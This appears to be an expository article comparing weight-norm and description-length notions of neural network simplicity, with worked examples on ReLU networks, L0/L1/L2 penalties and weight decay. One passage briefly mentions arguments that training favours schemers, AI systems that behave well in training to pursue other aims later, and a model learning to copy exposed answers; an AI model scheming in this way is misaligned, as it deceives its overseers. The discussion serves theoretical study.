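# When the neural network with the smallest weights is not the one with the shortest description

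## What does it mean to call one network simpler than another?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights so that the network gives the right outputs on a collection of examples, the training data. Almost always, many different settings of the weights fit these examples equally well but give different outputs on other inputs. Researchers usually appeal to simplicity to explain which setting training finds. Some mean that the weights are small, while others mean that the network, or the function it computes, has a short description. The first idea comes from statistics and the second from the theory of computation, and their definitions don't guarantee that the same network is simplest in both senses.

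### Many networks for the same data

The usual small example is the two-layer ReLU network. ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero: ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). The network passes its input x to a row of k neurons. Neuron i takes a weighted sum of the coordinates of x, adds a constant bᵢ (its bias), applies ReLU and multiplies the result by an output weight aᵢ. The network's output is the total, plus one more constant:

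f(x) = a₁ ReLU(w₁·x + b₁) + … + aₖ ReLU(wₖ·x + bₖ) + c

When x is a single number, the graph of each neuron's output is a line with one bend, and the graph of the whole network's output is made of straight pieces. Two neurons are enough to compute the absolute value, as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

A network is an interpolating solution if it fits every training example exactly. Suppose the training examples map 0 to 0, 1 to 1, and 2 to 2. The single neuron ReLU(x) interpolates them, and so does ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which is the straight line y = x. These two functions differ only for negative inputs. At −1, for example, the single neuron gives 0 and the line gives −1. Adding neurons can create wiggles between the examples, so infinitely many functions interpolate them.

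Swapping two neurons changes a network's list of weights but not its output. In *Sufficient Conditions for Stability of Minimum-Norm Interpolating Deep ReLU Networks*, El Harzli, Nam and colleagues (2026) point out that, because of such symmetries, very different sets of weights may produce the same function. "Simple" can therefore describe the weights or the function, and much confusion comes from switching between the two meanings.

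### Small weights

Three common measures of the size of a network's weights are L0, the number of nonzero weights; L1, the sum of their absolute values; and L2, the sum of their squares. For the weights 3, 0 and −4, these are 2, 7 and 25. Strictly, the L2 norm is the square root of the sum of squares, here 5, but ranking networks by either gives the same order.

L2 gets most of the attention because of weight decay, a training penalty that pulls every weight towards zero. The plain version adds a small constant λ times the sum of squared weights to the loss, the error score that training reduces. Each training step then also shrinks every weight by the same fraction, so a weight of 10 loses ten times as much as a weight of 1. Large models now usually train with a "decoupled" variant, which shrinks the weights in a separate operation. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov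 Complexity*, notes that the classical interpretation of the penalty, as a prior belief that weights follow a bell curve around zero, does not hold for this variant.

A penalty on weights is indirectly a penalty on functions. Minimising it amounts to finding the smallest weights that compute each function, then comparing functions by the size of those weights. The smallest weight norm with which a given architecture can compute a function is called the function's representation cost. In *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?*, Savarese, Evron and colleagues (2019) calculated this cost exactly for two-layer ReLU networks with one input and unlimited width, using half the sum of squared weights and leaving out biases. The cost is the larger of two numbers. The first is the sum of all the changes in the graph's slope, regardless of sign. The second is the absolute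 value of the sum of the slopes at the far left and far right. Unlimited width is a less restrictive assumption than it sounds, because for N examples at least one of the networks with the smallest weights needs at most N + 1 neurons.

On the three examples above, the formula gives the slightly odd result that the straight line y = x has a larger norm than ReLU(x). ReLU(x) bends once, by 1, and its outer slopes are 0 and 1, so its norm is 1. The line never bends, but its outer slopes add up to 2, so its norm is 2. No interpolating function has a norm below 1, so the smallest-norm criterion does not select the line. Many theorists use a variant, the R-norm, which does not penalize linear parts. The line's R-norm is 0 and the bent function's is 1, so the choice of norm determines which function counts as simplest on this dataset.

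The smallest norm also does not always single out one function. Savarese and colleagues trained a network of 20 neurons and another of 100 to fit the same ten points under a very light penalty (λ = 0.00001), and compared both with the graph that connects the points with straight lines. The three functions differed visibly between the points, but all had the smallest possible norm, 4.35.

### Margin

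For classifiers, theorists usually use a margin instead of requiring an exact fit. A classifier gives each possible answer a score and picks the highest. Its margin on one example is the score of the correct answer minus that of the best wrong answer, and its margin on a dataset is its smallest margin on any example. Raw margins mean little because scaling up the weights can inflate them. For example, tripling all the weights of a two-layer ReLU network without biases multiplies every output by 3² = 9, with a factor of three from each layer. The exponent is called the homogeneity degree, and it equals L for a ReLU network with L layers and no biases. To remove the effect of scaling, researchers such as Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, divide the weights by their norm before measuring the margin.

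Maximizing the margin at a fixed norm is then the same as minimizing the norm at a fixed margin. For example, if the degree is 2, a network with norm 1 and margin 0.04 needs its weights multiplied by 5 to reach a margin of 1. A network with norm 1 and margin 0.25 needs them only doubled.

Wei, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Regularization Matters*, tied this to weight decay. They took the standard loss for classifiers, added λ times a power of the norm, and assumed that the outputs scale with the weights in the way just described and that some network of the given architecture classifies every example correctly. They proved that as λ shrinks to zero, the normalised margin of the global optimum converges to the largest margin that the architecture allows. The network that attains it is the max-margin solution. Their informal explanation is that for small λ the loss behaves roughly like

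exp(−Nᵃγ) + λNʳ

where N is the norm, a the homogeneity degree, γ the normalised margin and r the power used in the penalty. A tiny λ leaves N free to grow, and a slight edge in γ then multiplies a large number inside the exponential. With Nᵃ at 500, moving from a margin of 0.10 to one of 0.11 cuts the error term by a factor of about 150.

The theorem concerns the global optimum, but training may stop elsewhere. Wei and colleagues proved that a noisy version of gradient descent (repeated small steps downhill on the loss) gets close to the optimum in a reasonable number of steps, but their proof covers two-layer networks of infinite width and assumes a smoothness condition that ReLU does not meet at zero. El Harzli and colleagues write that the usual test for an optimum cannot distinguish a global minimum from a local one or a saddle point, so they assume an oracle that returns the smallest-norm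 network. Much of the theory about small norms relies on similar idealisations.

Margin also does not account for a network's size. Wei and colleagues observe that the largest attainable margin never falls when a network gets wider, because a wider network can reproduce a narrower one by setting its extra weights to zero.

### Short descriptions

"Short" has at least three meanings in this literature: few non-zero weights, few bits to write the weights down, or a short program that computes the network's function.

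The number of non-zero weights, or L0 measure, can be a very poor guide to representation cost, which depends on the norm of the weights. No finite ReLU network can represent the curve y = x² exactly, so its L0 measure is infinite. But its representation cost is modest. For the curve between −1 and 1, continued by straight lines on either side, the formula of Savarese and colleagues gives exactly 4. The curve also has a short description, since the expression "x²" takes two characters to type.

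Measuring a network's description length in bits requires a code agreed on beforehand. The most basic code uses the same number of bits for every weight, so the description length is the number of weights times the bits per weight. A sparse code records only the non-zero weights and their positions. In a network of a million weights, each position takes 20 bits, so a thousand non-zero weights of 8 bits each need 28,000 bits instead of 8 million, and 20,000 of those bits record positions. Short descriptions are useful because there are few of them, which limits how badly a short rule that fits the data can do on new examples. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard bound. If the shortest rule that fits 100,000 random examples takes 1,000 bits, then with 95 percent confidence it errs on at most about 0.7 percent of new examples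 from the same source.

The most demanding notion of a function's simplicity is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes it in a fixed programming language. Changing the language shifts this length by at most a constant, roughly the size of a translator between the two languages. On a finite dataset, though, that constant can outweigh everything else, and Musat concedes that the right choice of language can make almost anything look simple. There is also no general method for finding the shortest program because, as Koutník, Gomez and Schmidhuber write in *Searching for Minimal Neural Networks in Fourier Space*, there is no upper limit on how long that program may run.

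A fixed piece of software can run any network once it has the weights, so the shortest program for a function is never much longer than a description of any network that computes it. The program may also be far shorter than any such description.

A model with a single small weight can still need a long description. For example, one weight can store the numbers 5, 2 and 7 if each is written in three binary digits (101, 010, 111) and the digits are joined after a binary point, which gives 0.669921875 in decimal. Multiplying this by 8 gives a whole part of 5. Multiplying the fractional part by 8 gives a whole part of 2, and repeating the step gives 7. Boué (2019), in *Real numbers, data science and chaos*, used this principle to build a smooth formula with one adjustable parameter that reproduced animal shapes, a voice recording and small pictures. For 1,000 data points at 8 bits each, the parameter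 needs about 8,000 bits, or some 2,400 decimal digits. Boué states that the formula does not generalise, because the parameter only stores the data. Yet the model is as simple as a model can be by L0, which counts nonzero weights, and the square of its parameter is also small because the parameter lies between 0 and 1.

Real hardware stores each weight in a limited number of bits, which prevents the trick in this extreme form, and Boué needed special software for the arithmetic. Musat rules out the trick by assuming fixed precision, partly because networks with unlimited precision would be more powerful than any ordinary computer.

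A network's weights can have a large sum of squares and few zeros but still have a short description. For example, one line of code can fill a 1,000 by 1,000 grid by setting the weight in row i and column j to cos(2πij/1000). Fewer than 1% of these weights are zero, and their squares add up to about half a million.

| Weights | Non-zero | Sum of squares | Bits, each weight written out | Shortest program |
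|---|---|---|---|---|
| One weight storing 1,000 random 8-bit readings | 1 | below 1 | about 8,000 | about 8,000 bits |
| 1,000 weights storing one such reading each | about 1,000 | about 330 | 8,000 | about 8,000 bits |
| 1,000 × 1,000 cosine weights, rounded to 8 bits | about 993,000 | about 500,000 | 8,000,000 | one line of code |

Koutník and colleagues found a milder version of the same effect in networks that perform tasks. They described weight matrices by a few frequency coefficients, much as image compression does, and searched through the short descriptions in order of length. In one task, the network receives a signal at the start of a corridor and must recall it at the end to turn the right way. A network of seven neurons, with 77 weights by their layout, took 19 bits to describe and solved corridors of length 5, 50 and 1,000. A smaller network, with four neurons and 32 weights,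 had a longer description of 21 bits and solved only the shortest corridor. These are toy tasks, and the bit counts would change under another coding scheme.

In *Discovering Neural Nets with Low Kolmogorov Complexity and High Generalization Capability* (1997), Jürgen Schmidhuber complained that the simplicity measures network researchers used were less powerful and universal than those based on programs. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) treats a short description of the parameters active on an input as only a proxy for a short description of the computation they carry out, and leaves a general measure of computational simplicity as an unsolved problem.

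### The question

Given the same training data, then, is the smallest-norm network also the shortest, in any of these senses?

The definition matters because arguments about what training favours rely heavily on the word "simple". In a recent example, Yang and colleagues argue that a language model trained on complete worked solutions may learn to copy an answer exposed elsewhere in the text, because the copying rule is shorter than the intended one and training is biased towards simplicity. Their formal learner picks the shortest description, but they list parameter counts and weight norms together as standard complexity measures, and applying their result to real training assumes that the measures behave alike. Arguments that training favours schemers, AI systems that behave well during training in order to pursue other aims later, often make the same assumption less explicitly. Musat proves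 that in one class of networks the smallest norm and the shortest program agree, up to a logarithmic factor, as functions grow more complex. For three points and a straight line, the answer depended on whether the complexity measure counted linear parts.

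## How do the L0, L1 and L2 rankings pick different weights for the same data?

L0, L1 and L2 rank weights differently even in linear models, which multiply each input by a weight and add up the results. These models have no hidden neurons or ReLUs, so we can find the best solution under each measure with a few lines of algebra.

### Identical inputs

Suppose a model has k inputs that always carry the same number, like the readings of k thermometers hanging side by side. One training example sets every input to 1 and requires an output of 1. The model fits it whenever the weights add up to 1:

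w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ = 1

One weight of 1 with all the others at zero satisfies this, and so do k weights of 1/k. The single weight has an L0 norm of 1, which is the minimum because a model whose weights are all zero outputs 0. The equal split has an L0 norm of k.

The two solutions tie under L1. The weights in any solution sum to 1, and their absolute values can't sum to less than that, so the L1 norm is always at least 1. It is exactly 1 for every solution without a negative weight.

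For L2, write each weight as 1/k plus a deviation dᵢ. The deviations must add up to zero, so the cross terms cancel and the sum of squares is

1/k + d₁² + d₂² + … + dₖ²

Any deviation from the equal split raises the sum of squared weights, so the equal split is the only minimum, with a sum of 1/k. The single weight gives a sum of 1, which is k times as large. With 100 inputs, the sums are 0.01 and 1.

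Zou and Hastie (2005), in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, proved more generally that if two inputs are identical throughout the data, any strictly convex penalty gives them equal weights. A penalty is strictly convex if the average of any two different solutions has a lower penalty than the two solutions have on average. L2 is strictly convex, but L1 isn't, so under L1 any split of the pair's combined weight is equally good. Zou and Hastie had genetics in mind, where a dataset may cover thousands of genes and fewer than 100 samples, and genes in the same biological pathway can rise and fall together. The lasso, which is regression with an L1 penalty, tends to keep one gene from such a group, and the choice is arbitrary.

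All these solutions give the same output as long as the inputs stay identical, but their outputs can differ when an input fails. If one of 100 thermometers reads 1 too high, the equal split's output rises by 0.01. The single-weight model's output rises by 1 if it uses the faulty thermometer, and otherwise doesn't change.

### Three features and two examples

In a slightly richer case, the three measures select three different functions. A model has features A, B and C and must output 1 on two examples:

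- A = 0.1, B = 1, C = 0
- A = 0.1, B = 0, C = 1

Feature B is active only in the first example and feature C only in the second. A model that uses only B and C is therefore a lookup table, which stores each training answer separately and uses no rule. Feature A is active in both examples, but weakly.

The weights are a, b and c. Fitting the examples requires 0.1a + b = 1 and 0.1a + c = 1, so b and c both equal 1 − a/10 and only a is free.

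The L0 optimum is a = 10, which makes b and c zero and leaves only A's weight non-zero. Setting a = 0 leaves two non-zero weights, and every other value leaves three.

Under L1, the cost for a between 0 and 10 is

a + 2(1 − a/10) = 2 + 0.8a

The L1 norm is smallest at a = 0, and it is larger for any a outside the range. The L1 optimum therefore uses only B and C, with weight 1 each, for a norm of 2. Using A alone gives a norm of 10.

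Under L2, the squared cost is

a² + 2(1 − a/10)² = 2 − 0.4a + 1.02a²

The slope, −0.4 + 2.04a, is zero at a = 10/51, where b and c are both 50/51. The L2 optimum therefore uses all three features, and its sum of squared weights is 100/51, or about 1.961, compared with 2 for B and C alone and 100 for A alone.

All three solutions fit the training data exactly, but they make different predictions on new inputs. If A appears at 0.1 without B or C, the solution that uses only A gives 1, the lookup table gives 0, and the three-way mix gives about 0.02.

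The L1 and L2 results also depend on the number of examples. Suppose each new example has A at 0.1 and one private feature at 1, and again requires an output of 1. With n examples, the lookup table has an L1 norm of n, while A alone has an L1 norm of 10. Under L1, the lookup table is therefore best for up to nine examples, the two tie at ten, and A alone is best from the eleventh onwards. Under L2, the best solution shifts gradually towards A, whose optimal weight is 10n/(100 + n). With 100 examples, A supplies half of each output and the private features supply the rest. With 900, A supplies 90 percent, and every private feature still has a weight of 0.1. Under L0, A alone is best from the second example onwards.

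### Corners and round surfaces

A plot of two weights, one on each axis, shows where the zeros come from. The pairs of weights that fit a single example form a straight line. The pairs whose norm is at most some limit form a shape around the origin. This shape grows as the limit rises, and it first touches the line at the solution with the smallest norm.

The shape is a disc for L2 and a diamond for L1. The diamond's corners lie on the axes, where one of the weights is zero. The diamond first touches the line w₁ + 2w₂ = 2 at the corner (0, 1), while the disc first touches it at (0.4, 0.8). A disc can first touch a line on an axis only if the line crosses that axis at a right angle, which happens only when one of the inputs is zero. With two identical inputs, the line w₁ + w₂ = 1 is parallel to one side of the diamond and touches that whole side, which produces the L1 tie. The disc touches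 this line only at (½, ½).

With three weights, the diamond becomes an octahedron and the disc becomes a ball. In the three-feature example, the lookup table (0, 1, 1) is the midpoint of the octahedron's edge between the corners (0, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 2). The line of solutions meets the A axis only at (10, 0, 0), and an octahedron large enough to reach that point already contains the lookup table. The settings with at most one non-zero weight are the entire axes, so a solution on the A axis ranks first under L0 however far it is from the origin.

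Cutting a weight from 0.01 to 0 lowers the L1 penalty by 0.01 but the L2 penalty by only 0.0001, so the L2 pressure on a weight fades as the weight shrinks. Starting from the lookup table, a tiny weight ε on A lets B and C shrink by ε/10 each. This raises the L1 total, because it adds ε and removes only 0.2ε, but it lowers the L2 total when ε is small, because it adds about ε² and removes about 0.4ε. Zou and Hastie cite a proof that, among penalties that add up |w|^q for some fixed q of at least 1, only q = 1 can produce exact zeros. Donoho and Tanner (2006) write in *Thresholds for the Recovery of Sparse Solutions via L1 Minimization* that least-squares (minimum-L2) solutions typically have only non-zero entries.

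### When L1 finds the sparsest solution

Finding the solution with the fewest non-zero weights is NP-hard in general, according to *Decoding by Linear Programming*, so no known method is fast on all large problems. Minimising L1 is a linear program, which standard software solves efficiently. Researchers have therefore worked out when the two problems have the same solution.

*What is the Largest Sparsity Pattern that Can Be Recovered by 1-Norm Minimization?* (2019) states that L1 recovers every solution with at most s non-zero weights if and only if the null space property holds. This property requires that, for any change to the weights that leaves every training output the same, the absolute changes in any group of s weights add up to less than the absolute changes in the rest. If the property fails, L1 misses at least one of these solutions.

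Both examples above fail this condition for s = 1. With identical inputs, moving one unit of weight from one input to another changes the group by 1 and the rest by 1, which is a tie. In the three-feature example, the change (10, −1, −1) leaves the outputs unchanged but alters the weight on A by 10 and the other two by 2 in total. Reversing this change replaces a large weight on A with small weights on B and C. L0 and L1 can still agree for some targets. If the two training examples in the three-feature case required outputs of 1 and 0, both rankings would pick B alone.

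Much of the disagreement in the three-feature example comes from the features' different scales. In most large systems, L1 and L0 pick the same solution if a sparse enough one exists, according to *For most large underdetermined systems of linear equations the minimal 1-norm solution* (2006). But that result assumes that every feature has been scaled to the same length, meaning the square root of the sum of its squared values over the examples. B and C have length 1, but A has length 0.14. If A is scaled up to length 1, its value in each example becomes 0.71 and the weight it needs falls from 10 to 1.41. A alone then has an L1 norm of 1.41, against 2 for the lookup table, so L1 agrees with L0. L2 still disagrees, because its optimum puts 0.71 on A and 0.5 on each of B and C. That solution has a squared L2 norm of 1, compared with 2 for either A alone or the lookup table.

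Another condition, the restricted isometry property, is sufficient but not necessary. It requires the data to nearly preserve the length of every weight vector with few non-zero entries. Random data tend to have this property. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) proves that random matrices with enough rows nearly preserve the lengths of all the vectors in a given set, and it describes this effect as central to compressed sensing, the reconstruction of signals from few measurements. The features inside a trained network aren't random draws, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that they have the restricted isometry property, and exact duplicates among them always break the null space property.

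Candès, Wakin and Boyd (2007), in *Enhancing Sparsity by Reweighted L1 Minimization*, attribute the difference between the measures to how they treat magnitude. L1 penalizes large weights more than small ones, while L0 penalizes all non-zero weights equally. In their example, the equations are 2x₁ + x₂ + x₃ = 1 and x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃ = 1. The sparsest solution is (0, 1, 0), with an L1 norm of 1, but minimizing L1 gives (⅓, 0, ⅓), with a norm of ⅔. Penalizing x₁ and x₃ three times as heavily as x₂ makes (0, 1, 0) the solution with the smallest weighted L1 norm, though choosing those penalties requires already knowing the sparsest solution.

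The practical method of Candès and colleagues estimates a penalty factor for each weight. It solves the L1 problem, sets each weight's factor to 1/(|w| + ε) for a small constant ε, and solves again, so that small weights are penalized more heavily. In one test, the task was to recover a signal of 512 numbers, 130 of them non-zero, from 256 measurements. Plain L1 returned 256 non-zero numbers, and two rounds of adjusting the factors recovered the signal exactly. The method doesn't fix either three-weight example, because the first L1 solution sets the weight that should be used to zero. Its factor then rises to 1/ε, and it stays at zero. Candès and colleagues warn that the procedure can settle in a local minimum.

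Gradient descent can reach the sparse solution too, if the penalty is L1. Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025), in *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, trained linear models on data generated by weights that were mostly zero. With a small L1 penalty, the model first settled near the least-squares fit and recovered the sparse weights much later, after a delay inversely proportional to the product of the step size and the penalty strength. With an L2 penalty alone, it never recovered them, whatever the size of the starting weights.

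### Counting the bits

Ranking the solutions by description length requires a code for numbers. In *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) encode each weight as a fraction, with one bit for the sign followed by the numerator and the denominator. The code for 0.02234, which is 1117/50,000, is therefore longer than the code for 0.1, which is 1/10, even though 0.02234 is the smaller number. They developed this line of work on networks that learn formal languages, such as strings of balanced brackets.

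*Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks* (Lan, Geyer and colleagues, 2021) specifies the code for whole numbers. The code for n starts with as many ones as the base-2 logarithm of n, rounded up, followed by a zero and then n in binary. The number 1 becomes 01, which is 2 bits, and 10 becomes 111101010, which is 9 bits. The weight 1/10 takes 12 bits, with 1 for the sign, 2 for the numerator and 9 for the denominator, while 0.02234 takes 57.

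The encoding of each connection must also include its type and the number of the unit it leads to. With three inputs, the output is unit number 4, so this adds 7 bits per connection. Weights of zero need no connection, so they add no bits. The three-feature solutions then compare as follows.

| Solution | Weights on A, B, C | L0 | L1 | Squared L2 | Bits for the weights | Bits with connections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
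| A alone | 10, 0, 0 | 1 | 10 | 100 | 12 | 19 |
| B and C | 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 10 | 24 |
| All three | 10/51, 50/51, 50/51 | 3 | 2.157 | 1.961 | 77 | 98 |

The L2 optimum has by far the longest code, because its weights solve an equation that spreads the prediction over every feature, and such solutions are rarely round numbers. The lookup table's squared norm is only 2 percent higher, but its weights take 67 fewer bits. Counting only the weights, the lookup table is 2 bits shorter than A alone, but A alone is shorter once the code also names the connections. A difference of a few bits on two examples is weak evidence. A cruder code that uses 32 bits for each non-zero weight and none for positions would reproduce the L0 ranking, at 32, 64 and 96 bits.

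With 100 identical inputs the gap is larger. One weight of 1 takes 21 bits including its connection, while 100 weights of 1/100 take 3,400 bits. But a short program can set every weight to 1/100 in a loop, as with the grid of cosine weights, so the two solutions have nearly equal Kolmogorov complexity.

Abudy and colleagues add that small weights can "smuggle" information through their precision, as Boué's single parameter does.

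### Rotating the inputs

The L0 and L1 rankings depend on which quantities count as the inputs. With four identical inputs, one could replace them with half their sum and three half-differences, such as (x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄)/2. This rotates the coordinates, possibly with a reflection, so it loses no information. The training input (1, 1, 1, 1) becomes (2, 0, 0, 0).

In the new coordinates, the equal split of four weights of ¼ becomes a single weight of ½, and the solution with a single weight of 1 becomes four weights of ½. This reverses both the L0 ranking and the ranking by the fraction code. The two solutions were tied with an L1 norm of 1, but now have L1 norms of ½ and 2, respectively. Their squared L2 norms are still ¼ and 1. The length of the shortest program for each solution changes by at most the number of bits needed to describe the change of coordinates, which is small here.

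Ng (2004) proved the general fact for logistic regression, a linear classifier that outputs probabilities, in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*. Rotating the inputs and the weights together changes neither the outputs nor the sum of squared weights. The L2-penalised optimum therefore makes the same predictions however the data are rotated.

This is a disadvantage when only a few of the original inputs matter. Ng proved that for any learning method with this invariance, there are problems with a single relevant input where the number of training examples needed grows at least in proportion to the number of inputs. For logistic regression with an L1 penalty, the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of irrelevant inputs. In his simulation with one relevant input and 100 examples, the L2 model's error rate approached 50 percent, the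 rate for random guessing, as the number of inputs increased towards 1,000, while the L1 model's error stayed low.

Ng also lists multilayer networks trained by backpropagation as rotation-invariant if their initial weights come from a distribution that is the same in every direction. He does not prove this, and the claim covers only rotations of the inputs. Rotating the hidden layer changes the function because ReLU acts on each hidden neuron separately. The hidden neurons are therefore a fixed set of coordinates, and a penalty on squared weights can affect whole neurons differently from how it affects single weights in a linear model.

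## Does weight decay spread a computation out or concentrate it?

With a hundred identical thermometers, the L2 penalty spread the weight evenly over all the inputs. This preference for dense solutions does not carry over to networks with hidden neurons, although people often generalise from such cases. A hidden neuron's contribution is a product of input and output weights, and a squared penalty on the two factors of a product acts as an L1 penalty on the product, which favours sparsity.

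### From squared weights to an L1 penalty on neurons

Consider one neuron, a·ReLU(w·x + b), and write ‖w‖ for the size (the L2 norm) of its input weights. Multiplying w and b by a positive number t and dividing a by t leaves the output unchanged, but it does change the penalty. If a = 8 and ‖w‖ = 2, the squares add up to 68. With t = 2, both sizes become 4 and the squares add up to 32. The inequality between arithmetic and geometric means gives the lowest possible value:

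½(a² + ‖w‖²) ≥ |a|·‖w‖

The two sides are equal exactly when |a| = ‖w‖. Rescaling never changes the right-hand side, so the cheapest version of this neuron costs 16. Summing over all the neurons gives the smallest half-sum of squares that rescaling can reach:

|a₁|·‖w₁‖ + … + |aₖ|·‖wₖ‖

This sum, which excludes biases, is the network's total weight. If every neuron's input weights have size 1, the total weight is the L1 norm of the output weights. *A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets* (Ongie, Soudry and colleagues, 2019) starts from this equivalence and credits it to earlier work by Neyshabur and colleagues.

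*Scaling Laws and Spectra of Shallow Neural Networks* (2025) describes an even simpler case, a linear model in which each weight is the product of two trained numbers. Squared penalties on those numbers turn the problem into the lasso. In the three-feature example, the squared penalty would then favor the lookup table over the three-way mix, even though the data and the available functions are the same.

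Within a neuron, the penalty still spreads weights over identical inputs, as it did with the thermometers. *Deep Learning Meets Sparse Regularization* (2023) identifies the combined effect as the group lasso, a penalty that adds up the sizes of groups of weights without squaring them. The group lasso tends to set whole groups to exactly zero and leave most weights in the other groups nonzero.

### How many neurons the smallest norm needs

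The L1 form explains why the smallest norm never requires many more neurons than there are examples. Suppose a network fits n examples with the smallest possible total weight and has more than n neurons. Each neuron produces a list of n outputs, one per example. With more than n lists, at least one must be a weighted sum of the others, so we can change the neurons' output weights in fixed proportions without changing any training output. As we do this, the total weight changes at a constant rate until an output weight reaches zero. That rate must be zero, because otherwise moving in one direction or the other would lower a total that is already minimal. We can therefore continue until some output weight reaches zero, remove that neuron, and repeat until at most n are left.

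The R-norm does not penalize the linear part of a network, so that part can account for d + 1 of the n constraints, where d is the number of inputs and n is the number of training examples. Ardeshir, Hsu and Sanford (2023), in *Intrinsic dimensionality and generalization properties of the R-norm inductive bias*, prove that some interpolating solution with the smallest R-norm has at most n − (d + 1) neurons plus a linear part. For 1,000 examples with 10 inputs, the bound is 989 neurons, however wide the network is.

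Other solutions with the same norm can have many more neurons. Suppose the training examples map 0 to 0, 1 to 0, 2 to 1, and 3 to 3. The graph must have slope 0 somewhere on the left and slope 2 somewhere on the right, so its slope must change by at least 2 in total. A single neuron, 2ReLU(x − 1.5), fits the data with a total change of exactly 2. So does ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(x − 2), and so do 1,000 small, equal bends spaced evenly between 1 and 2.

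| Fit | Neurons | Total weight | Sum of square roots | Total weight, biases included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One bend at 1.5 | 1 | 2 | 1.41 | 3.61 |
| Bends at 1 and 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3.65 |
| 1,000 bends between 1 and 2 | 1,000 | 2 | 44.7 | 3.62 |

The last two columns show ways of breaking the tie. One is to raise each neuron's weight to a power p below 1 before adding them up. The table uses p = ½. *Global Minimizers of ℓ^p-Regularized Objectives Yield the Sparsest ReLU Neural Networks* (Nakhleh and Nowak, 2025) proves that for one-input networks, the solutions with the smallest total weight always include one with the fewest neurons, and that a small enough p selects such a solution. For several inputs, it proves a similar result in which the count covers the non-zero input weights and biases of the active neurons. How small p must be depends on the data.

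The other way is to penalise biases as well, which makes a neuron's penalty depend on where its bend lies. Nakhleh and Nowak cite a proof by Boursier and Flammarion that this selects a fit with the fewest neurons, provided the data never curve the same way for too many points in a row. In the four-point example, that fit's advantage is only about 1 percent, so a light penalty would do little to push training towards merging the two bends.

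Different fits can also tie on neuron count. If the examples map 0 to 0, 1 to 0, and 2 to 1, a single neuron can fit them with a bend at 1 and a slope change of 1, or with a bend at 1.99 and a slope change of 100. The first fit has the smaller total weight.

When a network has more than one input, the two rankings can disagree. Ardeshir and colleagues found datasets that a function varying along only one direction can fit, but where the smallest-norm network needs neurons pointing in many directions.

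All these results describe the best solution, which ordinary training may not reach. *PathProx* (2022) observes that gradient descent with weight decay seldom produces the sparse solutions that theory predicts. *Variation Spaces for Multi-Output Neural Networks* (2023), however, cites experiments in which deep networks ended up with few active neurons after many iterations. Sparsity may take this long to appear because weight decay acts slowly. If each step shrinks weights by 0.01 percent, a useless neuron's weights halve only about every 7,000 steps, and they never reach exactly zero. *PathProx* proposes a training algorithm that uses a different kind of step and tends to find the sparse solutions.

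### The cost of copying a neuron

The simplest way to spread a computation out is to copy a neuron exactly. Suppose the neuron has homogeneity degree v, so multiplying all its weights by s multiplies its output by sᵛ. Replace it with m copies and divide every weight in each copy by m^(1/v). Each copy then outputs 1/m of the original, and together they reproduce it. The squared norm of each copy is smaller by a factor of m^(2/v), but there are m of them, so the total changes by a factor of

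m · m^(−2/v) = m^(1 − 2/v)

| Degree v | Example | Squared norm, 8 copies | Squared norm, 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A weight in a linear model | × 1/8 | × 1/1,000 |
| 2 | A ReLU neuron with input and output weights | × 1 | × 1 |
| 3 | A neuron that squares its weighted sum, with an output weight | × 2 | × 10 |
| 4 | A neuron that cubes its weighted sum, with an output weight | × 2.8 | × 32 |

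The number of parameters increases by a factor of m in every row. Thermometers belong to the first row, where spreading the computation out reduces the norm. In the second row, one neuron and a thousand copies of it have the same norm, although the copies' weights take a thousand times as many bits to write out. From v = 3 onwards, copying raises both the norm and the parameter count.

These factors depend on the penalty as well as the neuron. Morwani and colleagues' result on modular addition uses a norm whose exponent matches the neuron's degree, so splitting a neuron into identical copies does not change the penalty. The rule also covers only exact copies, so it does not determine whether two neurons that do different things have a smaller total penalty than one that does both.

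### Copies in deeper networks

In a network with more layers, how much copying increases the squared norm depends on how the copies connect. A chain of three weights, each equal to 1, with a ReLU after each of the first two, has a squared norm of 3. Eight separate chains with every weight equal to ½ compute the same function, since each chain contributes ½ · ½ · ½ = ⅛. They have 24 weights and a squared norm of 6, twice that of the single chain, as the table gives for v = 3.

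The copies can also be fully connected, so that each of the eight neurons in the first hidden layer feeds all eight in the second. The function stays the same if the eight input weights and the eight output weights are each 1/√8 and the 64 weights in between are each 1/8. Each layer's squares add up to 1, so the squared norm is 3, as in the original chain, but the network has 80 weights instead of 3.

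Copying a single hidden neuron therefore doesn't increase the weight-decay penalty in a ReLU network of any depth, because only the weights into and out of the neuron change. Replacing a whole separate pathway through L layers with m copies multiplies the penalty by m^(1 − 2/L). *Deep Learning meets Nonparametric Regression* (2022) proves that in networks made of parallel subnetworks, weight decay is equivalent to a penalty on the scale of each subnetwork raised to the power 2/L. With four layers the power is ½, which gives the square-root penalty that separated the three fits above.

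### Linear layers and low rank

The 64 middle weights form an 8 × 8 matrix whose entries are all 1/8, and its weight decay penalty is the same as that of a single weight of 1. This is because the sum of a matrix's squared entries equals the sum of its squared singular values. Singular values are the factors by which the matrix stretches its input along a set of perpendicular directions, and the number of non-zero ones is the matrix's rank. This matrix has rank one, and its only non-zero singular value is 1.

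Researchers have studied what happens when a network builds one matrix as a product of L trained matrices, with no ReLU between them. The extra layers add no new functions, but they change the cost. Ongie and Parhi (2026), in *Representation Costs in Data Science*, give the known formula for the smallest average sum of squares per layer, where σ₁, σ₂ and so on are the singular values of the product:

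σ₁^(2/L) + σ₂^(2/L) + …

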